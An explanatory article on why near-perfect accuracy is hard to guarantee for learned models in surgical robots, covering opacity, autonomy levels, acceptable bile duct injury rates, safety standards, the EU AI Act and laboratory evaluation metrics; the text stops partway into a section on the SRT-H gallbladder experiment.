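# Why near-perfect accuracy is hard to guarantee for AI in medical robots, and what opacity has to do with it

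## What learned models do in medical robots, and what opacity means

A medical robot is a powered machine that holds, guides or moves an instrument on or inside a patient. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first robotic surgery to 1985, when a robot helped take biopsies from the brain. In today's best-known system, the da Vinci from the US company Intuitive, the surgeon sits at a console and robotic arms at the operating table reproduce the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. According to figures cited by Yang and colleagues, the robotic share of general surgery operations rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

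For most of this history, engineers wrote the robots' software as explicit rules. Some newer systems also contain learned models, whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to examples. A mistake by the model may hurt the patient, so a manufacturer, a regulator or a hospital has to judge beforehand whether the model is accurate enough. How hard that is depends partly on where in the robot the model is used.

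### From camera image to movement

To remove a gallbladder through small incisions, the surgeon has to find the duct and the artery that lead to it, close each with clips, cut between the clips and free the organ from the liver. The main bile duct runs close by, and cutting it by mistake is one of the serious injuries of this operation. Suppose a robot placed the clips by itself.

A surgical robot that had to find a duct would start with video from an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. Each frame is a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of every point, without labels showing which points belong to the duct. A learned model adds a label to each region of the picture. Much of the learned software in surgery does this kind of recognition. For gallbladder removal alone, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists models that identify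 the current phase of the operation, track the instruments, mark zones where cutting is safe or dangerous, and assess whether the surgeon has exposed the duct and artery clearly enough to proceed.

Further software must turn labels such as "duct here, artery there" into a movement such as "bring the clip applier to this point, at this angle, and close it". A programmer can write that step by hand as geometric calculations, or a developer can train a policy, a learned model that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Some policies start from the raw video, so recognition and planning merge into one calculation and there may be no intermediate labelled picture for a surgeon to check. Vision-language-action models also take a spoken or written instruction together with the image.

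The last stage is the motor command. Software calculates how far each joint must turn to bring the instrument's tip to the planned position. A controller then continually compares each joint's measured angle with the intended one and corrects the difference. Engineers normally write this part from the equations of mechanics.

Errors in recognition can lead to errors in movement. If the recognition model mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct, a robot that can place a clip to within a fraction of a millimetre will still clip the wrong duct. In most robotic surgery today, a surgeon acts between recognition and movement and can ignore a bad label. Yang and colleagues propose an intermediate arrangement for procedures inside blood vessels, such as pulling a clot out of a brain artery. In their proposal, software outlines the vessels in a scan and suggests a route and a sequence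 of subtasks, a clinician approves them, and the robot carries them out under supervision.

### Why the weights give no reasons

To train a recognition model, people first mark the duct, the artery and so on in a large number of video frames. Those frames often come from few patients; *Evolving surgical teams* puts the usual number of cases in the dozens. The model begins with arbitrary weights and its first outputs are nonsense. A training program measures the gap between each output and the human label, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would widen or narrow the gap, and shifts the weight slightly in the helpful direction. Then it repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, if f(x; w) is the output for image x with weights w, and y is the human label, training searches for weights that make the sum

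Σ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

as small as possible, where L measures the size of a mistake and i runs over the training examples. The sum covers only those examples. It contains no term for patients outside them.

Imitation learning applies the same procedure to movement. Developers train a policy on recordings of surgeons doing the task, and the label for each moment is the movement the surgeon made next. In reinforcement learning, another common method, the policy produces trial movements, often in simulation, and the training program adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward.

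The result differs from a hand-written rule such as "stop if the tip comes within two millimetres of the marked boundary". An engineer gave the number two its meaning, and a colleague can check it without looking at the rest of the program. A weight has no such meaning. It is one multiplier in a long calculation, it usually affects the output for many different images, and its effect depends on the values of the other weights. Prat, Francos and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, note that leading image-recognition networks in 2019 commonly had more than 50 to 100 million weights, and they present a recent model with 1.4 million as compact. The number of weights is only part of the problem, since a list of a million prices is still readable because each price means something by itself.

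Training can also produce any set of weights that reproduces the labels. One set might identify the duct by its shape, another by the colour of the fat around it, and a third by a glare that happened to appear with ducts in the training videos. All three could score equally well on those videos but give different outputs for the next patient. Anyone with the weights can recompute every output exactly. Opacity here means that nobody, including the developer, can tell from those weights why the model gives an output, such as which of these cues it uses, or when it will fail.

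Trade secrecy is a separate problem from opacity, though people often confuse the two. A company may understand its device completely and decline to explain it. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* examined the published evidence for ten surgical robots on the market and found few peer-reviewed papers and little openness from manufacturers about how the devices function. A regulator or purchaser can end secrecy by demanding the documents. But a learned model remains opaque even if the manufacturer hands over every weight, because the outsider then knows only as much as the developer, and that may not be enough to understand the model.

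### Programmed machines that already act on tissue

Medicine accepted some time ago that machines may act on patients, so the difficulty with AI in medical robots lies elsewhere. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, describe several machines that change tissue while a clinician only supervises. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In some joint replacements, the surgeon approves a plan and registers the anatomy (matches the scan to the patient's bone), and a robot mills the cavity for the implant. In radiosurgery, a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the head.

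Gumbs and colleagues call this autonomy programmed rather than learned. The approved plan specifies the machine's task in numbers, so engineers can measure how closely the machine followed it. Such machines can still do harm. For example, a robot working from a careless registration will mill the wrong part of the bone, even if its cuts are precise. But an investigator can compare the plan, registration and cut to look for the step that went wrong.

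The pacemaker is a more extreme case, since it senses the heartbeat and responds on its own for years without a clinician approving each action. Gumbs and colleagues therefore place it at full autonomy "in all but name". The difficulty, then, comes from tasks for which nobody has managed to write down a rule, such as identifying which of several pinkish strands is the duct, rather than from autonomy alone. Developers use learned models for precisely those tasks, so they have no complete written rule to check the model against.

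Real systems can combine the two. A learned model may outline the bone or vessel that an approved plan is based on, and the clinician's approval then also serves as a check on the model.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The names of the levels vary slightly between papers. The last column of the table gives the count from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which screened 37,981 records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. Its scale starts at level 1.

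| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself | Outside the scale |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one specific task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and executes it once the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
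| 4 | High-level autonomy | Chooses and changes its own strategy under supervision | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Does the same with no surgeon involved | 0 |

The review also shows that autonomy and machine learning were only loosely related in those years. Manufacturers had declared machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, Senhance and Cirq, which used it for limited tasks such as steering the endoscope camera, taking measurements and lining up the system with the patient. Manufacturers advertised machine learning in three more robots but did not mention it in their FDA summaries. TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee replacements, reached level 3 with no mention of machine learning in its advertising or FDA summary. Nineteen of the 49 robots came with clinical test data.

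These figures are now out of date. By December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That total is not split by level and may be based on a different definition of a robot, so it cannot be added to the table. Prat and colleagues still used the older figure of 6% for level 3 in September 2026.

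Authors also grade the same kind of machine differently. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3, Gumbs and colleagues put it at level 4, and Prat and colleagues list preprogrammed bone drilling at level 2. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* also gives level 2 to dental robots that prepare the jawbone by themselves. The grade depends largely on whether the grader looks at who made the plan or who does the cutting. An international technical report, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, avoids some of this disagreement by separating the questions of who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors the result. The level also does not show whether any of the software is learned, which limits its use for judging accuracy.

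### Clinical use at the end of 2026

The FDA cleared two surgical robots in late 2025, Medtronic's Hugo and a system from CMR Surgical (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). It authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*). Surgeons still control the instruments on robots of this type, and Prat and colleagues found no commercial system at level 4 or 5. Surgeons remotely controlled even the humanoid robots that made headlines in July 2026 for operating with no doctor in the room (Curl, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*).

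Learned models in clinical use mostly give people information. For example, Medtronic's Touch Surgery annotates the video of an operation and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case ends. But AI also moves some equipment during surgery on patients. Senhance has automated camera control, and The Robot Report describes an AI-guided autonomous camera on Levita Magnetics' MARS platform.

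Learned policies that clip, cut or sew remain in the laboratory. In the best-known example, a robot removed gallbladders ex vivo, on tissue taken from the body, in 2025. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) classes this result as preclinical. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports no human trials of policies trained with reinforcement learning. Regulators are nonetheless preparing for more autonomous robots. In September 2026 the FDA issued 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), and it scheduled a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities for 2 and 3 December.

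### Accuracy, failure rate and the question they raise

Developers usually report a model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that match the right answer on a set of test cases. The compact model that Prat and colleagues mention scored 91.5% on a benchmark for three-dimensional recognition, or about one wrong answer in twelve, and they warn that such a score is not evidence of clinical safety. But patients need to know the failure rate, which is how often, per use or per hour, the system makes an error that matters for safety.

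A recognition model's accuracy does not show how much harm its errors could cause. Video at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a model with 99% accuracy mislabels 900 of them. Most of those errors may be harmless flickers while no instrument is near anything delicate, but a single wrong label that persists for three seconds while a clip closes could be dangerous. Accuracy on individual steps can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. The ex vivo gallbladder procedure had 17 steps. If a robot performed each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete all 17 without a mistake in only about 84% of operations (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84).

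A function is safety-critical if its failure can cause death or serious injury. Choosing where to place a clip is safety-critical, but annotating a video after the operation is not. It is hard to show that a learned model fails rarely enough for a safety-critical function, partly because the model is opaque and nobody can work out its failure rate from its weights. Some of the difficulty would remain even if people could read the weights, because dangerous errors may be too rare to show up in a short trial and the next patient's anatomy may resemble nothing in the training videos.

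## Setting the failure rate a medical task requires

Someone has to set an acceptable failure rate for a task before anyone can judge whether a model meets it. Manufacturers of medical devices do this under ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and compares the results with limits it has already set. It then reduces the risks that exceed those limits and keeps monitoring the device after it goes on sale. ISO 14971 doesn't specify the limits, so the manufacturer has to derive them. If surgeons already perform the task, the obvious starting point is how often they cause the same harm.

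### Bile duct injury as a worked example

For a robot that removes gallbladders, one harm to control is an injury to the main bile duct that needs a repair operation. The definition must be this narrow so that two people reading the same hospital records count the same cases.

The injury is severe. *Outcomes of Complex Iatrogenic Biliary Tract Injuries* lists abdominal infection, narrowing of the duct, cirrhosis and sepsis among its consequences, and gives a reported death rate of 3% to 5.7% among injured patients. Bile leakage after the operation is more common. Mirzaei, Bergenfeldt and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Time Trends for Bile Leakage After Cholecystectomy*, found it in 1,738 of 152,413 Swedish patients, or 1.14%. Leaks need a separate limit because, with a single limit for all complications, a manufacturer could offset a few more severed ducts with a few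 fewer leaks.

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) estimates the surgeons' own rate of bile duct injury. It uses claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, for 737,908 patients aged 66 to 99 who had their gallbladder removed between 2010 and 2021. It counts injuries that led to a repair operation within a year. Among the 295,807 patients set aside to compare the two kinds of surgery, the rate was 0.23% after laparoscopic surgery (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) and 0.72% after robot-assisted surgery.

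The second figure describes surgeons steering a robot, so it does not measure the errors of autonomous software. Mullens and colleagues suggest that surgeons still learning to use the robot may account for part of the gap. They also sorted patients into three risk groups to test whether surgeons had used the robot on harder cases. In every group, the rate was about three times higher with the robot. It ranged from 0.15% for low-risk patients after laparoscopic surgery to 1.03% for high-risk patients after robotic surgery. Claims data leave out much of what makes an operation difficult, so some of the gap could still come from which patients were chosen for robotic surgery.

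Other published rates differ widely. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, a meta-analysis, includes a British study of 572,223 patients with a rate of 0.09% and a New Zealand study of 183 patients with a rate of 3.28%. The British study counted only injuries that needed reconstruction, while the New Zealand patients had all had stones cleared from the duct before the operation. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports major injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. In an analysis of 307,788 cases, cited in *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system*, the rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

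A manufacturer that picked its baseline after seeing its own results could therefore justify almost any rate. It has to fix the definition of the injury, the type of patient, the surgical technique and the period in advance. The rest of this example uses 0.23%, or 230 injuries in 100,000 operations. If 3% to 5.7% of the injured patients died, the injury would cause about 7 to 13 deaths per 100,000 operations.

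### Dividing the allowance

A robot with no more than 23 injuries per 10,000 operations would do at least as well as laparoscopic surgery in the Medicare data. That allowance covers the whole operation, so the manufacturer has to divide it among the possible causes of injury. In an invented example, it might give 10 to the recognition model, 8 to the policy that chooses movements and 1 to the motors and their controllers, and keep 4 in reserve for causes it has not thought of. A real manufacturer would have to justify its shares. Adding the shares does not understate the total risk, even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

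The recognition model's share then has to cover every action in which a wrong label could injure the duct. If the robot clips or cuts eight times in an operation, the allowance for each action is 10 in 10,000 divided by 8, or one wrong identification in 8,000.

A supervising surgeon could make a higher failure rate acceptable. Risk analysis under ISO 14971 commonly separates the chance that a dangerous situation arises from the chance that it then leads to harm. If the surgeon stopped nine out of ten wrong clips, the model could make one wrong identification in 800 and cause the same number of injuries. But the surgeon and the model may both make more mistakes with the same patients, such as those whose inflamed tissue hides the border between the two ducts. The surgeon would then stop a smaller share of the wrong clips in the patients where they are more common.

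A failure rate means little without its denominator. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a calculation by Sedlack, who used a method from factory quality control to convert one major injury in 1,500 operations into 95 defects per million opportunities. The same risk to patients is 667 per million when counted by operation, so the figure of 95 implies about seven opportunities for injury in each operation.

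The division also assumes that the parts can be separated. For a policy that goes straight from video to movement, the manufacturer can only set a joint allowance of 18 in 10,000 for recognition and planning. Opacity makes this worse because, when such a policy clips the wrong duct, nobody can tell from its weights whether it misidentified the duct or identified it correctly and moved badly.

### Seventeen steps in a row

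The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a procedure. If each of n steps fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table extends the earlier calculation for the 17-step gallbladder procedure to higher success rates.

| Success rate of each step | All 17 steps succeed | Procedures with at least one failed step |
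|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84.3% | 1 in 6 |
| 99.9% | 98.3% | 1 in 59 |
| 99.99% | 99.83% | 1 in 589 |
| 99.994% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

For the whole procedure to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 17,000 attempts. To match the surgeons' injury rate of 0.23%, meaning 99.77% of procedures cause no injury, each step can cause an injury only about once in 7,400 attempts.

Steps are independent if a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Real steps probably are not independent, since a patient with unusual anatomy may be difficult from start to finish. If failures cluster in the same patients, more procedures finish without any. With 99% success at each step, the share of flawless procedures could range from 83%, if no patient had more than one failure, to 99%, if the same 1% of patients had a failure at every step. Independence gives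 84%, close to the bottom of that range.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. A poor grip at step three may leave the tissue in a position the model has rarely encountered, which makes step four harder. A developer who tests each step separately, from a tidy starting position, will miss this effect and overestimate the success rate of the whole task.

*SRT-H* (2025), the paper on the gallbladder robot, argues that a system should recover from small mistakes, since no robot learning system is perfect. The robot's higher-level policy issues instructions in words, and a lower-level policy turns them into movements. When the robot drifts off course, the higher-level policy switches to a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To train this behaviour, people deliberately put the robot into bad positions and recorded how they got it out.

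If the robot corrects a share r of its errors before they do harm, the failure rate per step drops from p to p(1 − r). With 99% success per step, correcting nine in ten errors raises the success rate of a 17-step procedure from 84.3% to 98.3%.

Recovery helps only with errors that are still reversible. In one of the *SRT-H* videos, the robot aims the clip applier at both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one. The same error would have been much more serious after the clip had closed, and no later instruction can undo a cut. A manufacturer therefore needs to set a separate maximum failure rate for irreversible actions, and it cannot count on recovery to justify a higher one.

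### An hour of video

Accuracy per frame needs the same care. At 30 frames a second, a system with 99% accuracy is wrong on 1,080 of the 108,000 frames in an hour, which add up to 36 seconds of video.

If the wrong frames were spread evenly, one would appear every 3.3 seconds and last a thirtieth of a second. The robot's software could filter them out by acting only on the label that most of the last 15 frames share, which would add a short delay. Even if the errors were random and independent, at least 8 of 15 consecutive frames would be wrong less than once in ten million hours.

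But neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. Whatever misled the model in one frame, such as smoke, blood or an unusual duct, is usually still there in the next, so errors are likely to come in runs. In the worst case, all 1,080 wrong frames come in a single 36-second stretch. The filter would miss these errors because the model's outputs match from frame to frame.

The timing of errors matters just as much. If the eight irreversible actions take two seconds each, they occupy 480 frames, or 0.44% of the hour. A model that got all of those frames wrong and every other frame right would score 99.56%, higher than the model with 1,080 scattered errors. The location of an error within the image matters too. A boundary that is a few pixels off along the edge of the liver may not matter, but the same error beside the main bile duct could put a clip in the wrong place.

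A useful requirement for the recognition model would therefore be based on the number of wrong identifications at the moment of clipping or cutting, as the figure of one in 8,000 is. The field has no agreed measure of this kind. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, describes the lack of standard, clinically meaningful metrics as one of the main obstacles to regulating digital surgery. It warns that regulators may approve systems that score well on technical metrics but don't benefit patients.

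### What the standards and the law require

ISO 14971 leaves the figure to the manufacturer. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, does set numerical targets. It isn't a medical standard, but its scale is a useful comparison. It grades each safety function by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the targets from the 2010 edition, which differ between functions that act on demand and functions that run continuously.

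| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand, fewer than | Failures per hour, fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If each clip or cut counts as a demand, one failure in 8,000 meets level 3 and narrowly misses level 4.

Under the standard, a safety function receives a reliability target, but nobody has to demonstrate that its software meets the target. Developers follow recommended methods of writing software instead. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an oddity. They argue that the software still inherits the target, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown that software met one. They add that operating records alone are rarely enough, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software works inside. Opacity limits what assessors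 can learn about the inner workings of a learned model.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this category covers an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most medical devices with AI need this assessment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The manufacturer must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use, but the article gives no number. Recital 74 adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The appliedAI Institute points out in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

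The transparency duty in *Article 13*, in the amended text published by the European Commission, requires that hospitals be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of patients. The manufacturer has to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a company could probably comply with a model whose weights nobody can interpret, as long as it documented the model's behaviour well.

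These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations wanted medical devices to follow device law alone, and that legislators refused. The same amendment did move machinery out of the list that includes medical devices.

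These duties could still change. The amendment lets the Commission limit them where device law already protects patients equally well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary acts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission (2025) has also proposed reforming device law so that the AI Act would play only a limited role for medical devices. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on that reform (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

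Technical standards might eventually supply the missing detail. The Commission requested them in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. None of ISO 14971, IEC 61508 or the AI Act sets an accuracy figure for surgical AI.

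### Near-perfect, or as good as a surgeon

The rules give no figure, so people can reasonably disagree about the standard. Some would accept a robot that is at least as safe as a surgeon, while others think a machine should be nearly perfect before it may act on a patient.

The case for the surgeon's standard is that waiting for a near-perfect robot can leave more patients injured. Someone who needs a gallbladder removed will have the operation whether or not a robot does it. If surgeons injure 23 patients in 10,000 and a robot would injure 15, then keeping the robot out until it injures only 1 means eight more injuries for every 10,000 operations it could have done. "Near-perfect" is also hard to apply because nobody has specified what failure rate it allows. People can at least measure the surgeon's rate, and a reference to the "state of the art" arguably supports using it.

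The case for near-perfect accuracy rests on differences between models and surgeons that an average failure rate doesn't show. Surgeons make different mistakes from one another, but every hospital using the same version of a model has the same flaws, so a bad update could raise the injury rate at all of them before anyone noticed. A good update would spread just as fast, so this is more a reason for caution with each new version than for a permanently stricter limit. Guzman and colleagues also stress that surgical software guides irreversible actions in real time, which leaves no chance to cross-check a wrong recommendation. A surgeon who is unsure can stop and ask a colleague, and the surgeons' 0.23% already reflects that help. A robot that cannot tell when it is unsure doesn't know when to ask for help, so it has to be more accurate on its own.

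Part of the disagreement disappears once both sides measure injury rates over the same unit, whether a single step or a whole operation. To match surgeons over a whole operation, a robot must complete each of the 17 steps without injury about 99.99% of the time, which most people would call near-perfect. The two sides still disagree about whether the robot's injury rate for the whole operation should be lower than the surgeons' rate, and by how much.

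Matching the surgeons' rate is a sensible minimum standard, with some added margin because many hospitals will use the same model at once. No published rule sets the size of that margin. The minimum also depends on which surgeons the manufacturer chooses for the comparison. A company that compared its robot with surgeons who operate robotically could claim parity at an injury rate of 0.72%, which is still three times the rate for laparoscopic surgery in the same Medicare data.

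## Measuring how often learned models and robots fail in the laboratory

A manufacturer that has set a limit, such as one wrong identification in 8,000 clips or cuts, still has to find out how often its model fails. Developers usually start in the laboratory, where they run a recognition model on recorded video and compare its labels with people's, or have a robot attempt a task many times and count the successes. Both methods produce a percentage, but it can be far from the failure rate the manufacturer needs to know.

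### Scores for models that read the surgical scene

Some models outline organs in the picture. The usual score for them is the overlap between the model's outline and one that a person drew. If P is the set of pixels that the model labels as duct, and G is the set that the person labelled as duct, the Jaccard score is

J = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

This is the number of pixels that both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each marks 1,000 pixels and they agree on 800, the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67. The score doesn't show whether the errors are missed pixels or surplus ones, although one kind can be more dangerous. A missing strip along the main bile duct could let a robot cut there, while a surplus strip makes it keep its distance.

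An average score can be high even when a model makes a dangerous error. Suppose the liver covers 60,000 pixels of a frame, the gallbladder 30,000 and the main bile duct 600. A model that mislabels the whole duct as gallbladder but gets everything else right is correct on 99.3% of the pixels. Its Jaccard score is 1 for the liver, 0.98 for the gallbladder and 0 for the duct. The average over the three structures is 0.66, low enough to reveal a problem. But if the model also outlined 17 other structures and scored 0.95 on everything except the duct, the average would be about 0.90.

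Other models list the objects in view or draw a box around each. Precision is the share of their detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that they find. A model with 90% recall for the main bile duct misses it one time in ten, however high its precision.

Both numbers depend on a threshold that the developer chooses. The model gives each possible detection a confidence score, and the detection counts only if its score reaches the threshold. A lower threshold finds more real objects but usually adds false alarms. To calculate average precision, the developer moves the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. This area is a fair way to compare two models, but it does not show how many objects a robot will miss, because the robot works at a single threshold.

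### Tool detection in brain surgery

Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, tested how well models name the instruments in view during operations through the nose at the base of the skull. The team, mainly from the University of Chicago and the nonprofit Surgical Data Science Collective, had 67,634 labelled frames from 66 operations, showing 31 types of tool. They trained models on 53 of the operations and tested them on 20,016 frames from the other 13. Splitting the data by operation kept near-identical neighbouring frames out of opposite sides of the training and test split, where they would have inflated the scores.

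The main score was exact match. A frame counted as correct only if the model listed all the tools present and no others.

| Model | Weights | Training on these operations | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-m, a specialised object detector | 26 million | Yes | 54.73% |
| Gemma 3, a general model | 27 billion | Yes | 51.08% |
| Qwen3-VL, a general model | 235 billion | No | 14.52% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | No | 9.83% |
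| Always giving the most common answer | None | Not applicable | 13.41% |

The team tested 19 general vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, without giving them surgical training. Only Qwen3-VL did better than always giving the most common answer.

Giving Gemma 3 more adjustable weights did not fix this. In a series of shorter training runs, the team raised the number from 4.7 million to 2.4 billion. Accuracy on the training operations rose from 35.9% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the new operations stayed below 40%. A developer who had tested only on the training operations would have reported a nearly perfect model. Skobelev and colleagues blame a shortage of specialised data more than the size of the models. For example, one tool, the aspirating dissector, appeared in 88 training frames and 2,319 test frames.

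The small model's lead over the trained version of Gemma 3 calls for some caution, because the small model learned from boxes people had drawn around the tools, while Gemma 3 learned only from lists of tools. When the team trained another small network on the lists alone, it reached 39.6%. Gemma 3 also did better than the small model on a public set of gallbladder videos with only six types of tool, scoring 83.02% to the small model's 81.37%. Five commercial general models from early 2026, without surgical training, scored between 30.73% and 69.15% on those videos, though newer general models may do better.

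Exact match is a strict score, since one overlooked cotton pad makes the whole frame wrong. But unlike the recall figures for individual tools in the skull-base operations, it doesn't show which tools a model misses.

| Tool | Test frames showing it | Recall, YOLOv12-m | Recall, trained Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction tube | 10,685 | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| Drill | 2,116 | 95.9% | 79.0% |
| Surgical knife | 1,422 | 90.4% | 4.9% |
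| Bipolar forceps | 263 | 34.6% | 0% |
| Backbiting rongeur (a bone-biting tool) | 1,041 | 24.3% | 1.9% |

Gemma 3 missed the knife in about 1,350 of the 1,422 frames that showed it. Its precision for the knife was 92%, and its ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a confidence threshold, was 0.939 out of 1. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher confidence to a random frame with the knife than to a random one without it. The model ranked the frames well, but its confidence rarely passed the 50% threshold. A lower threshold would have found the knife in more frames but also raised more false alarms. In the gallbladder videos, both trained models found the scissors in only about 60% of the frames that showed them, despite exact-match scores above 80%.

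People with no clinical experience did much better than the models. The three annotators who labelled the skull-base frames worked from descriptions and example pictures, and reviewers corrected fewer than 10% of their frames. Skobelev and colleagues describe the annotators as near-perfect after minimal training, and Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* reports that non-experts far outperformed the models. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because their own labels, once corrected, became the answer key. But the gap is so wide that a fairer test would probably not reverse the result.

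Errors in the answer key limit what such a test can measure. If one label in a hundred is wrong, those errors are 80 times as common as the one-in-8,000 failures the manufacturer is looking for, so someone would have to recheck every disagreement between the model and the key. The study calculated a 95% confidence interval of 54.03% to 55.44% for the small model by resampling frames as if they were independent. But the frames come from only 13 operations, so accuracy in the next operation could easily fall outside that range.

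Tools are also easier for a model to recognize than anatomy. A steel instrument has a known shape, while fat, blood or inflammation can cover a vessel that the surgeon must not cut, and labelling that vessel takes expert knowledge. Studies in this area may also test clinicians and models together. The American College of Surgeons' *AI May Have Value Assisting Clinician Detection Accuracy in Cerebral Aneurysm* (2026) presents one such study, by Williams, Zhou and colleagues. A cerebral aneurysm is a weak, bulging spot in a brain artery, and a surgeon who clips it has to spare the healthy vessels nearby. A result for clinicians assisted by a model depends on both, so a manufacturer cannot use it as the model's own miss rate.

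### Why recordings are not enough for a robot that moves

The easiest test of a policy also uses recordings. The developer shows the policy each recorded image and measures how far its proposed movement is from the one the surgeon made. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that a policy with a better score on this test can perform worse when it controls the robot.

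One team was building a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix and trained it on recordings of surgeons using hand-held instruments with motion sensors attached. They compared 31 designs in a physics simulator, with 16 attempts of 15 seconds each. An attempt counted as unsafe if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from the trocar, the tube through which it enters the body. In one series, the team let training change more and more of the network that processes the images. The average error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of unsafe attempts rose from 6% to 69%.

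A flaw in the training data was just as hard to detect by testing on recordings. The sensors reported their readings with different delays, and the team normally corrected for this. Without the correction, the error on recordings was slightly lower (0.138, compared with 0.148), but the robot safely lifted the appendix in only 19% of attempts, compared with 81% with the correction.

One likely reason is that in a recording, the next image always follows from the surgeon's movement, whatever the policy predicts, so small mistakes never build up. When the policy controls a robot and moves slightly too far, it receives an image that the surgeon's movements never produced, and its next movement may be worse. Because the policy is opaque, the developer has to let it act to find out which small errors will grow.

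Testing policies in a simulator poses no risk to tissue, but the results can be misleading. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found seven studies that had tested policies both in simulation and on real equipment. Success rates on the real equipment ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

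The gallbladder experiment in *SRT-H* covered only the clipping and cutting part of the operation. Its 17 steps included grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube.

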